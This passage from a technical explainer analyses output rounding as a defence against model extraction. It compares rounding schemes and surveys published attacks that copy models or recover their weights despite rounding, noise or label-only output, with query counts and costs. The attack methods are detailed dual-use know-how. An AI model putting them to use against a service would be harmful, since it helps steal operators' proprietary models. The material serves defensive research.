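A floor above zero keeps the loss finite, but a floor that is too high can do more damage than the zeros. Suppose the service in the 1,000-class example replaces every 0.00 with 0.001. The 999 small classes then have a combined probability of 0.999, the total is 1.599, and renormalising cuts the top class from 0.60 to 0.38. The floor has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of classes.

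Reznik builds the floor into the levels instead. Suppose the service shares out N units among K classes and class i receives k_i of them. Its reported probability is then

(k_i + β) / (N + βK)

in place of k_i/N. The constant β is positive, so no class gets zero, and the probabilities still sum to one. Reznik found that β = 1/K seems to work best when the aim is to keep the errors small. With three classes and ten units, the lowest level is 0.030 and the highest 0.939. The floor reveals nothing new, since there are exactly as many possible answers as before.

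Rounding can also create ties. Probabilities of (0.44, 0.36, 0.20) become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and renormalising can't break the tie because it scales both leading values equally. The operator can return the predicted class alongside the rounded values, which reveals at most one more bit in a two-way tie.

### Rounding to a total of one

An operator can also choose the rounded values together, so that they sum to one from the start. Largest-remainder rounding does this by rounding every probability down, then giving the leftover units to the entries that lost the most. At one decimal the unit is 0.1, so (0.47, 0.36, 0.17) is 4.7, 3.6 and 1.7 units. Rounding down gives 4, 3 and 1, which leaves two of the ten units. The first and third entries each lost 0.7 of a unit, the most of the three, so they get one unit each, and the result is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

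Böcherer and Geiger (2013), in *Optimal Quantization for Distribution Synthesis*, prove that no other vector with the same step and a total of one has a smaller total absolute error. Reznik's algorithm for finding the nearest grid point first rounds every entry to the nearest level, giving 5, 4 and 2 units, then removes the extra unit from the entry that rose most. Here that is the second entry, which rose by 0.4 of a unit, so the result is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The two procedures always agree except when remainders are equal.

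Parliaments face the same task when they allot seats in proportion to votes. *Rounding Probabilities* (Happacher and Pukelsheim, 1996) recommends a family of seat-allotment methods that multiply every share by the same number, round the results, and adjust that number until the rounded results have the right total. Multiplying (0.47, 0.36, 0.17) by 9.6 instead of 10 and rounding to the nearest whole number again gives 5, 3 and 2.

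Keeping the sum at one means that some entries no longer go to the nearest level. Here 0.36 becomes 0.3. By Reznik's formula, the largest possible error in one entry is Δ(1 − 1/K), or 0.067 with three classes at one decimal, compared with 0.05 when each entry is rounded separately. With many classes it approaches a whole step. Sande, in *Guaranteed Controlled Rounding for Many Totals in Multi-way and Hierarchical Tables*, counts the departure from the nearest value as a benefit for confidentiality. An attacker who sees 0.3 has to allow for anything from 0.233 to 0.367.

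Rounding so that the total stays at one also prevents some answers from revealing more than others about the original probabilities. Away from the edges of the scale, every answer then covers an equally large region of possible probabilities, eight times the area of the triangle that rounds to (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) when each probability is rounded separately. *Frequency tables*, sdctools' guidance for statistical agencies, recommends the equivalent for tables of counts, called controlled rounding, because it leaves no mismatched sums from which someone could "unpick" the original values.

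The table compares the options for this email at one decimal. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in the entries shown, and the last column gives the limit in bits per answer.

| Method | Answer | Error | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the total alone | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.10 | 166 | 7.4 |
| Renormalise | 0.455, 0.364, 0.182 | 0.03 | 163 | 7.3 |
| Largest remainder or nearest grid point | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.12 | 66 | 6.0 |
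| Reznik's levels above zero, β = 1/3 | 0.485, 0.394, 0.121 | 0.10 | 66 | 6.0 |
| Top class and "all other classes" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06 | 24 | 4.6 |

Largest-remainder rounding needs a rule for breaking ties between equal remainders. If a model gives three classes a probability of 1/3 each and the output is rounded to tenths, one class has to get 0.4. Böcherer and Geiger give the extra tenth to whichever entry comes first, so the output is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the first class appears more likely than the others when it isn't. Picking at random for each query would be worse for the defender, because an attacker who repeated the query and saw the answer change would know that the remainders were exactly equal.

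It also works badly with long tails. In the 1,000-class example at two decimals, the top class gets 60 of the 100 units, and 40 of the small classes get one unit each. Those 40 are reported at 0.01, about 25 times their true probability, while the remaining 959 are reported at zero. In a real model the tail is uneven, so the 40 would be the most probable of the small classes, and the output would reveal them to an attacker. Rounding each probability separately would have reported them all as 0.00.

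Böcherer and Geiger also show that the best grid point depends on how one measures error. Under an information-theoretic measure based on the ratios between rounded and exact probabilities, the best point can be quite different and may give units to fewer classes. The point with the smallest absolute error may therefore not suit an operator's customers if they care about log loss.

### Which step comes last

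The service has to renormalise before rounding to keep the answer on the grid. If it rounds first, renormalising moves the values off the grid, and rounding them again doesn't restore a total of one. For example, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) renormalises to (0.455, 0.364, 0.182), which rounds back to (0.5, 0.4, 0.2).

The service should therefore pick the predicted class from the exact probabilities and combine any classes the operator doesn't want to list into a single entry. In the 1,000-class example, this leaves 0.60 and 0.40, which largest-remainder rounding doesn't change. If the operator wants a minimum probability above zero, the lowest level should be that minimum, as in Reznik's formula, because raising the zeros after rounding would again make the total differ from one.

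Probabilities should also be rounded only once. NCES's *Rounding Numbers and Percentages for Reporting in Text*, a standard for American education statistics, requires staff to round from the original figure and not through a series of roundings. A probability of 0.4496 rounds directly to 0.4 at one decimal, but a service that stores it as 0.45 and later rounds it again may report 0.5. The resulting error of 0.0504 is slightly above 0.05, the most that rounding once to one decimal can produce.

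## Copying a model from rounded answers

An attacker can copy a model either by solving for its parameters or by training a new model to imitate it. Rounding hinders solving, which requires accurate numbers, but an imitator can learn from a large number of roughly correct examples. In most published tests, rounding to one decimal has lowered the imitator's accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

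### Solving for the parameters

A two-class logistic regression multiplies each of its d input features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. An attacker who sees the exact p can undo the conversion, which gives

w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

The attacker chose the features x and can calculate the right-hand side, so d + 1 independent answers are enough to find the d weights and the constant b.

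Tramèr and colleagues ran this equation-solving attack on models with up to 112 features. It took 41 queries on average, and the copies predicted the same class as the originals on every input tested. An attacker can send all the queries in one batch. The number of queries depends only on how many features the model has, so training on a huge dataset gives no extra protection.

With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker uses an optimiser to find parameters that reproduce the answers. A model with c classes has c(d + 1) parameters, and that many queries, 260 on average, gave perfect copies. On Amazon's service, the researchers used 650 queries to copy their own handwritten-digit recognition model in 70 seconds, for seven cents. Copying small neural networks with 99.9% agreement took about 5,400 queries on average.

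### How rounding widens each equation

Rounding p turns the right-hand side of the equation into an interval about Δ / (p(1 − p)) wide, and many sets of weights satisfy it.

For example, a model has one feature, with a weight of 1.5 and a constant of −0.5. The attacker queries x = 0 and x = 1, where the probabilities before rounding are about 0.378 and 0.731. The table shows which weights fit the answers.

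| What the attacker sees | Possible values of the weight |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 1.5 |
| Two decimals: 0.38 and 0.73 | 1.44 to 1.53 |
| One decimal: 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.82 to 1.72 |
| One decimal, with two more queries at x = −1 and x = 2 | 1.18 to 1.72 |

Querying new inputs narrows the range because their rounding errors differ, but repeating a query does not. Inputs with a probability near 0.5 help most, since their intervals are the narrowest. If the errors behave like random noise, a least-squares fit gains about one decimal digit of precision for every hundredfold increase in queries. An attacker can usually do better by keeping only the weights consistent with every interval, since the range of remaining weights shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries.

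Labels alone can never determine the overall scale of the weights and the constant, because doubling them all changes the model's probabilities but none of its labels. Even probabilities rounded to one decimal place limit what that scale can be.

### Measured effects on softmax models

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attack on multiclass softmax models with probabilities rounded to two to five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copied models were still far better than those made from labels alone.

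They measured success by how often the copy and the original predicted different classes. Rounding to four decimals would have made the recovered parameters slightly less accurate, but not enough to change the predictions. The result is therefore better evidence about copying a model's behavior than about learning its exact weights.

Removing the probabilities altogether made copying slower but did not prevent it. For two-class linear models, an attacker can search between two inputs with different labels until they find a point almost on the boundary, then repeat the search in other directions. This took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. In adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a copy on the labels, queries the inputs the copy is least sure about, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, this produced copies that agreed with the original on more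 than 99% of test inputs.

For multiclass models, adaptive retraining needed 26,000 queries on average, 100 times as many as equation solving, to get similar results. At Amazon's price at the time, $0.0001 per prediction, those queries would have cost $2.60. An attacker who gets probabilities rounded to two decimals is better off than this, so rounding adds very little to the price of copying small models like these.

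### Decision trees

Rounding works better for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features, such as whether its size is above 40, until the input reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence, so an attacker has no equation to solve. But if one leaf has a confidence of 0.83117 and another 0.79402, the attacker can use the confidence to tell which leaf an input reached.

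In the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker changes one feature at a time and checks for a new leaf identifier. Suppose an object of size 50 reaches one leaf, while sizes 0 and 100 reach two others. By repeatedly halving the gaps, the attacker finds that the tree splits at 40 and 60. Tramèr and colleagues copied a 26-leaf credit-scoring tree exactly from BigML with 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when they left some features blank, which BigML allowed.

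The attack identifies a tree's leaves by their confidence values, and rounding can give two leaves the same value. For example, 0.83117 and 0.82904 both become 0.83. If the two leaves lie on either side of a split and have the same label, the attacker can miss the split. Rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack on four of the six classification trees tested. For the other two, rounding gave no protection until the service rounded to two decimals.

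One of those two trees had 51 classes, so an attacker could tell many leaves apart by their labels alone. The other had only two, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. The attack can still work when leaves share identifiers. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers before any extra rounding, and the version of the attack with blank features still matched it on every test input.

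Rounding the confidence did not protect regression trees, which predict a quantity such as a price. In the trees tested, each leaf predicted a different quantity, so the prediction identified the leaf. An operator could round the predictions too, but that would make the predictions customers pay for less precise.

### Training a surrogate

Attackers usually settle for an approximate copy of a large neural network. They send the service inputs, record the answers, and train a surrogate model to reproduce them. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) and *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this attack against rounding to one decimal place and several other defences.

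Both used four image classifiers, trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), CUB200 (200 bird species) and Caltech256 (256 kinds of object). The attacker sent 50,000 photographs from other public collections. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Tang and colleagues started it from a network already trained on a large set of photographs, which makes copying easier.

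The papers also tested defences that alter the answers deliberately:

- ModelGuard-W calculates, for each query, probabilities that should mislead a surrogate as much as possible. It keeps the top class and limits the total absolute change to 1.
- ModelGuard-S keeps a list of reference answers for each class and returns the first one within a total distance of 1 from the true answer. If there is none, it returns the true answer and adds it to the list.
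- QUEEN tracks how much of each class a customer's queries have covered. Past a threshold, it returns false probabilities meant to push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction.

The table gives the surrogate's accuracy, in percent, under the most successful attack on each defence.

| Classifier | Measured by | No defence | One decimal | Label only | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
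| CIFAR10 | Tang and colleagues | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | – |
| CIFAR10 | Chen and colleagues | 87.4 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 | – | 84.2 |
| CIFAR100 | Tang and colleagues | 66.0 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 59.7 | – |
| CIFAR100 | Chen and colleagues | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.4 | 59.1 | – | 58.4 |
| CUB200 | Tang and colleagues | 71.3 | 66.3 | 53.3 | 67.7 | 55.6 | – |
| CUB200 | Chen and colleagues | 80.8 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 76.5 | – | 70.2 |
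| Caltech256 | Tang and colleagues | 83.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 75.2 | – |
| Caltech256 | Chen and colleagues | 83.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 78.3 | – | 72.4 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, rounding to one decimal lowered the surrogate's accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points or not at all. In the eighth, CUB200 in the ModelGuard paper, it fell by 5 points. The size of the effect on CUB200 is uncertain because, even without a defence, the two papers' results for this classifier differ by more than 9 points, although both describe the same architecture, source of photographs and number of queries.

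Returning only labels hindered copying more than rounding did, but the attacker still got a useful copy. On CIFAR10 it lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about 2 points. Tang and colleagues attribute this small drop to the dataset's few classes, which make the model easy to copy from labels. QUEEN was the most effective defense in every comparison that included it, but it also lowered the service's own accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, whereas rounding did not change the predicted class.

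Rounding hindered attackers more when they had few photographs of their own. In a second attack, Tang and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 photographs and altered these to generate more queries. The best CUB200 surrogate reached 28.5% without a defence and 15.6% with rounding. On CIFAR10, rounding made a difference of only about one point. Attackers who start with no photographs and synthesise every query may need millions of queries, according to *DivQAT*.

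The researchers had trained these models themselves. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead copied commercial services that recognise emotions in faces. Google's service reported its confidence as one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". To test this kind of output on other services, they sorted the probabilities from Amazon and Face++ into coarse intervals and trained their copies on the midpoints, so that anything from 0.5 to 0.7 became 0.6.

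For Amazon, the copy's agreement with the service fell by 1.7 percentage points on average across four sets of photographs. For Face++, it rose slightly on two sets and fell slightly on the other two. The copies were nearly as good as before, even though these intervals were coarser than one-decimal rounding.

### Estimating the answer before rounding

An adaptive attacker who knows the rounding rule can estimate the exact answers and train on those estimates instead of the rounded values. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the exact answers that round to the reported one, weighted by how likely each is.

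For example, a service that rounds each probability separately might report (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). If all combinations of probabilities are equally likely, the average of those that round to this answer is (0.467, 0.367, 0.167). The true probabilities for the email in the previous section were (0.47, 0.36, 0.17), so using this average instead of the rounded answer reduces the total error from 0.10 to about 0.013.

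Tang and colleagues built an attack based on this principle. The attacker generates a million plausible probability vectors, applies the defence to each, and stores the results in a table. When the service returns an answer, the attacker finds the matching entries and averages their original vectors. The researchers generated the vectors near the target's true outputs, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have.

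Another approach, D-DAE, trains a neural network to recover the exact answers from the altered ones. The attacker trains small models of their own and applies the defence to their outputs, and the network learns from the resulting pairs of altered and exact answers. A poorly performing network can make the surrogate less accurate. Against rounding on CUB200, the surrogate trained with D-DAE had 46.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for one trained directly on the rounded answers.

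The lookup table worked better. On the three classifiers with 100 or more classes, it recovered 38% to 64% of the accuracy that a surrogate trained directly on the answers lost to rounding. Its effect was far larger against ModelGuard-W. On Caltech256 with that defence, the table raised the surrogate's accuracy from 56.0% with direct training to 80.8%.

The difference comes from how the defences change the answers. ModelGuard-W can move an answer a long way, but an attacker who knows the rule can largely reverse the change. Rounding merges many exact answers into one, which nobody can fully reverse. But the merged answers were close together, so their average is a good estimate of the original. ModelGuard-S merges answers that are much further apart. On Caltech256, the table raised the accuracy of the surrogate trained against ModelGuard-S by only 3.5 points, to 75.2%.

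Tang and colleagues attribute rounding's weakness to the large number of possible answers it leaves. With 256 classes, a vector of one-decimal probabilities that sum to one can carry up to about 58 bits, compared with 8 for a label. On Caltech256, the largest total change to any answer was 1.0 for both rounding and ModelGuard-S, yet rounding gave much less protection. The typical changes may have been very different, so the equal maximums don't show that both methods would degrade customers' answers equally.

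### Why imitation tolerates rounding

Training adjusts the surrogate's logit for each class in proportion to the gap between the surrogate's probability and the reported one. Rounding to one decimal shifts each reported probability by at most 0.05, so it changes each adjustment only slightly. For the email above, the rounded values have a total error of 0.10, compared with 1.06 for training on the label alone, which is equivalent to using (1, 0, 0). Over 50,000 queries, many of the rounding errors also cancel, because some are upward and others downward.

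The errors don't cancel for small probabilities that rounding sets to zero. A bird classifier may give several similar species 2% or 3% each, and rounding to one decimal removes this information about which species resemble each other. This may be why rounding did the most damage on CUB200 in the ModelGuard paper, though the QUEEN results don't show the same pattern.

Exact recovery is also a stricter goal than matching the model's predictions. In the one-feature example, two answers rounded to one decimal left the weight anywhere between 0.82 and 1.72, so an attacker's estimate could be off by as much as 45%. But the predicted class changes only where the probability crosses 0.5, which is at x = 0.33 in the original model. Any copy that fits the two rounded answers puts this crossing between 0.15 and 0.50. For inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, such a copy therefore predicts the same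 class as the original at least 95% of the time.

When Tramèr and colleagues copied multiclass models using labels, the copies agreed with the originals more often on ordinary test data than on random inputs, apparently because the ordinary inputs lay further from the boundaries between classes. Someone who wants a free substitute for a service needs agreement only on ordinary inputs, but recovering the exact weights of a deep network requires measuring small differences between nearby answers, which rounding removes first.

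## How an attacker recovers the lost precision

Once a service rounds its outputs, an attacker who wants the network's exact weights can no longer measure tiny differences between outputs. The attacker can instead search for the inputs at which the rounded output jumps, or compare inputs that are further apart. If the service adds randomness, the attacker can also average many outputs. These methods usually take more queries than an attack on exact outputs, so rounding slows recovery but only sometimes prevents it.

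### Searching for the bin edges

If a service that rounds to one decimal returns 0.4 and 0.5 for two almost identical inputs, the unrounded probability for both must be very close to 0.45, the boundary between the two rounded values. An attacker who finds such a pair knows the probability almost as precisely as if the service had returned every digit.

To find an edge, the attacker repeatedly halves the gap between two inputs with different answers, as in the attack on decision trees. Each query reveals about one more bit of the edge's position, so 20 queries locate it to within a millionth of the original distance.

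Take the earlier model with one feature, a weight of 1.5 and a constant of −0.5. At one decimal, four ordinary queries left the weight anywhere between 1.18 and 1.72. Searching between x = 0 and x = 1, the attacker finds that the output jumps from 0.4 to 0.5 at x = 0.1996 and from 0.6 to 0.7 at x = 0.7460. The hidden probabilities there are 0.45 and 0.65, which correspond to logit gaps of −0.2007 and 0.6190. The weight is therefore

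(0.6190 + 0.2007) / (0.7460 − 0.1996) ≈ 1.50

With 20 queries for each jump, the attacker knows the weight to within about 0.000003. Exact probabilities would have revealed it in two queries, so rounding multiplied the number of queries by about 20 but hardly limited the precision.

Coarser rounding leaves fewer edges between levels for an attacker to find, but finding each one takes about as many queries as with finer rounding. Eleven levels have ten edges, while a two-class label has only one, at a probability of 0.5.

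In a linear model, all inputs on the same bin edge have the same logit, so an attacker can work out the ratios between the weights even if the operator hides the edge values by naming the bins "low" and "high".

The search works best on inputs that the attacker can adjust finely. A pixel in an ordinary photograph has only 256 brightness levels, and an email can change only by whole characters, so the attacker may not be able to get very close to an edge.

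### Comparing inputs further apart

To recover a deeper network, an attacker measures slopes, meaning how fast the output changes as the input moves in some direction. Suppose they query two points, each at a distance R from the input of interest, on opposite sides. Rounding shifts each answer by at most Δ/2 and their difference by at most Δ. The points are 2R apart, so the error in the slope is at most

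Δ / (2R)

With a rounding step of 0.01, the slope can be off by 5 when R is 0.001, but by only 0.005 when R is 1. If the step is ten times coarser, the attacker can still get the same accuracy from two queries by moving ten times as far, as long as the model is linear between the two points.

In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the network is a linear function of its input. When a first-layer neuron switches, the slope changes by an amount proportional to that neuron's weights. An attacker who measures the slope on both sides of the switch learns those weights up to a common factor.

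In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov published an attack that recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries. The attack uses exact outputs and relies on differences between them of around 10⁻¹¹. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (2026), Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against this attack and then designed an attack adapted to rounding. They rounded the network's raw output score to N bits of precision, using a step of 2^(1−N).

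The original attack succeeded in eight of nine runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or below. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion, so it seemed to stop the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. But storing the weights at 16 bits left the attack almost as effective as before, because the attacker can still measure the network's slopes exactly.

In the adapted attack, the attacker starts with a small R and quadruples it until the two answers are at least 64 levels apart, which keeps the error in the slope to about 1.5%. They also check that the answer at the midpoint is about halfway between the other two. If it isn't, a neuron has probably switched, and they halve R. They discard any point where they can't get the two answers at least four levels apart this way. They measure slopes along many random lines, collect the changes in slope, group them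 by direction and treat each group as one neuron's weights.

| Bits (N) | Rounding step | Average relative output error | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

To count as successful, the adapted attack only had to produce a copy whose average error was less than half the average size of the true outputs. The best copies had much smaller errors, about 0.01% at 32 bits and under 10% at 20 bits.

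The networks were tiny and trained on random data. The six runs used one network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden neurons (about 220 parameters) and another with 40 inputs and 20 hidden neurons (about 840). The largest network tested had 80 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and about 3,300 parameters. Copying it took 7.7 million queries at 32 bits, and the attack failed at 16 bits even with 31.5 million queries.

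Noman and colleagues attribute the failures at 16 bits and below to two conflicting requirements. The two queried points have to be far enough apart to span several levels, but close enough that no neuron switches between them. They conclude that rounding to 8 bits is safe, with an output error of about 0.1%.

Their own results contradict this. In a preliminary test, they attacked a deeper network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 15 neurons each. At 8 bits the copy's error was about 11%, well within their definition of success, and the attack failed only at 4 bits. They used a single random seed, so the test is weak evidence of how often the attack would work, but one success is enough to show that 8 bits isn't safe for every network.

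Combining wider probes with a search for bin edges might also lower the threshold. The attack by Noman and colleagues counts the levels between two points without locating the jumps precisely. The hidden output changes by exactly Δ between neighbouring jumps, so an attacker who found both jumps by repeated halving would know the slope almost exactly. This would work wherever the output changes by two steps before a neuron switches. The failures at 16 bits therefore may not apply to a better attack.

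### The best distance for a smooth network

Many networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Their slopes change gradually, and an attacker can learn about the weights from the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* estimates the curvature in one direction from three queries:

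(f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)) / h²

Here f is the network's output and h is the distance moved. The estimate has two sources of error. Because the curvature itself varies, the formula is off by roughly Mh², where M depends on how quickly the curvature varies. The rounding errors in the three answers are also divided by h², which adds roughly Δ/h². Leaving out constant factors, the total is

Mh² + Δ/h²

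A short distance magnifies the rounding error, while a long one blurs the curvature. The total is smallest where its derivative, 2Mh − 2Δ/h³, is zero, which gives

h = (Δ/M)^(1/4)

At this distance the two errors are equal and add up to 2√(MΔ). If M is 1 and the service rounds to four decimals, the best distance is 0.1 and the total error is 0.02. At a distance of 0.01, the total error would be about 1, or 50 times as large.

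When the operator removes another decimal, the error grows tenfold for an attacker who keeps using a short distance, but only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, for one who switches to the best new distance. The attacker who adapts therefore loses only half a decimal of accuracy for each decimal removed.

The paper tests this on small image-classifying transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, a two-layer network, here with 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. The attack estimates the directions of the hidden neurons' weight vectors. A score of 1 means every recovered direction matches the true one, ignoring sign. With exact outputs, the attack scored about 0.92.

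The table shows the scores when the service rounded each output to four decimals and when it instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

| Distance h | Rounding | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A score of 0.33 is roughly what random directions would get, so both defences seemed to work at the original distance of 0.01. Moving 30 times as far restored almost all of the attack's accuracy.

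The attacker can choose a distance without knowing the true weights by trying several and keeping the one whose measurements best fit a set of neuron directions. Each distance takes 8,193 queries, so trying all five in the table takes about 41,000.

This attack needs direct access to the feed-forward block, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't offer. The attacker chose the block's 64 input values and read its raw outputs. The paper suggests that outsiders could get this access when a company splits a model into modules that can be called separately. Many modern language models also use a gated type of block that the attack doesn't cover. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how to measure curvature through rounding than about the risk to a typical service.

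### Averaging away randomness

An attacker can still recover the lost precision if the service rounds at random, which an operator might try as a defense against these attacks, and makes a fresh random choice for each query. For example, a probability of 0.544 could become 0.54 six times out of ten and 0.55 the other four, so the average is still 0.544. The attacker can repeat the query and average the answers. The typical error is about 0.005 after one query, 0.0005 after 100 and 0.00005 after 10,000.

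Halving the error by averaging takes four times as many queries, whereas halving it by searching for a bin edge takes only one more query. But averaging doesn't require a bin edge nearby, and it works against random noise added to the outputs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, calculate how much repetition an attacker needs. Their method adds fresh random noise to the logits sent to accounts that the operator suspects of copying the model. The noise has a variance of v, measured relative to the typical gap between the model's top two logits. To reduce this to a usable level, v_use, the attacker must send the same input at least M times, where

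M ≥ v / v_use

This limit holds no matter how the attacker combines the answers, provided they know nothing about the logits beforehand. Cutting the typical error to a tenth means cutting the variance to a hundredth, which takes at least 100 queries per input.

Wang and colleagues tested averaging on a classifier that sorts images into 100 classes, with enough noise added to reduce its accuracy to 75% of the original. A surrogate trained on one answer per image reached 50.0% accuracy. Averaging 4 answers per image raised this to 56.9%, and averaging 16 raised it to 60.4%, almost the same as the 60.5% reached without noise. Collecting 16 answers for each of the 25,000 images took 400,000 queries.

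The operator can remove the benefit of exact repeats by making the noise a fixed function of the input, so that the same image always gets the same noise. With this change, the surrogate stayed at 50.3% even with 16 repeats. The function has to depend on a secret key, or an attacker who knew the method could calculate the noise and subtract it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still average out fixed noise by slightly altering an image or paraphrasing a text, since each version gets different noise. This takes more work than repeating the exact query, but their experiments don't measure how much more.

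The lower limit also applies only to recovering the logits for one input. An attacker training a surrogate can learn from many inputs, which averages out some of the noise. In the same experiments, surrogates trained on one answer per image avoided roughly 40% of the accuracy loss that the noise caused in the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their method as making copying harder rather than preventing it. Since it can also reduce the model's accuracy for users by a quarter, they propose it only for suspicious accounts.

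### Randomising answers near a boundary

An attacker searching for an edge needs reliable answers close to it, so an operator could add randomness only there. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) does this for services that return one of two labels. It defines a zone around the boundary between the labels and randomly flips some of the answers inside it. At the strictest setting, the service flips 46% of these answers, so each is little better than a coin toss. The service stores each answer and returns it again if someone repeats the query.

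The service checks whether an input is in the zone by moving each feature up and down by a set distance and testing whether the label changes. For an input with 113 features, this can require 226 extra model runs.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on logistic regression and small neural networks that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous and predicted people's income bracket. For inputs in the zone, the defence reduced the agreement between copy and original by up to 12%. In three of the four tests, the service left more than 80% of labels unchanged. The width of the zone mattered more than the chance of flipping a label, because a narrow zone gave little protection however random the answers were.

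They say that an attacker can't locate the boundary more precisely than the zone's width, no matter how many queries they send. Their formal guarantee is narrower and limits what an attacker can infer from any two answers. The service still returns the true label slightly more often than the false one and randomises each new input separately, so an attacker could query about 800 slightly different inputs on the same side of the boundary and take the majority label, which would be right about 98% of the time. The experiments used line-search attacks from earlier work and did not test this averaging.

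*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a later article by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, extends the method to models with more than two classes. It also describes a version that does not confine false labels to a fixed zone, though most still occur near the boundary.

### Recovering weights from labels alone

Returning only the label is the coarsest possible rounding. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), earlier researchers regarded label-only access as a defence against exact recovery. The paper showed recovery was possible, but its method took exponential time and worked only on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

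A month later, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, described a faster approach for ReLU networks. The boundary between two labels is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, where it usually bends. An attacker can follow the boundary by repeatedly searching for the point where the label changes, and each bend reveals an input at which some neuron's weighted sum is zero. Enough bends caused by the same neuron determine its weights up to a common factor. The attacker then works out that factor's sign and moves on to the next layer.

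Carlini and colleagues reported that the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. They also reported extracting the 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons. Other researchers dispute how practical the attack is.

Researchers disagree about how long an attacker would need to work out which bends belong to the same neuron. The demonstration by Carlini and colleagues left out this time, which they said would be weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that it would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, on their computer for the first layer alone. Their faster method recovered that layer in 6.4 hours, but it still used access to the network's internals to find the bends.

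Researchers also disagree about how many queries the attack needs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that some neurons are active for almost every input. The attacker must see a neuron switch between active and inactive to recover its weights, and in trained networks the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with depth. If a neuron never switches, the original method can't recover it at all. Carlini and colleagues had considered such failures unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito and colleagues propose inferring the missing weights from their effect on the next layer instead.

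The early demonstrations on trained networks also relied on information from inside the model, such as which neurons had switched. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same three researchers (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) later carried out the whole attack using only labels. They copied networks that classify small pictures of digits and clothing. These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, or about 14,000 parameters. The attack recovered every neuron except those inactive for at least 99% of inputs, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random test inputs.

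The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At Amazon's 2016 price, those queries would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million, respectively. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any numbers as inputs, including ones that don't form a valid picture.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* cites label-only attacks and the work of Noman and colleagues to argue against relying on limited precision. The argument holds in principle, but the attacker can need many more queries. The 2020 attack on exact outputs needed about 3 million queries for a network with 100,000 parameters, whereas the label-only attack needed more than 1,000 times as many for a network about a seventh of the size.

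## Learning about training data and hidden inputs from rounded answers

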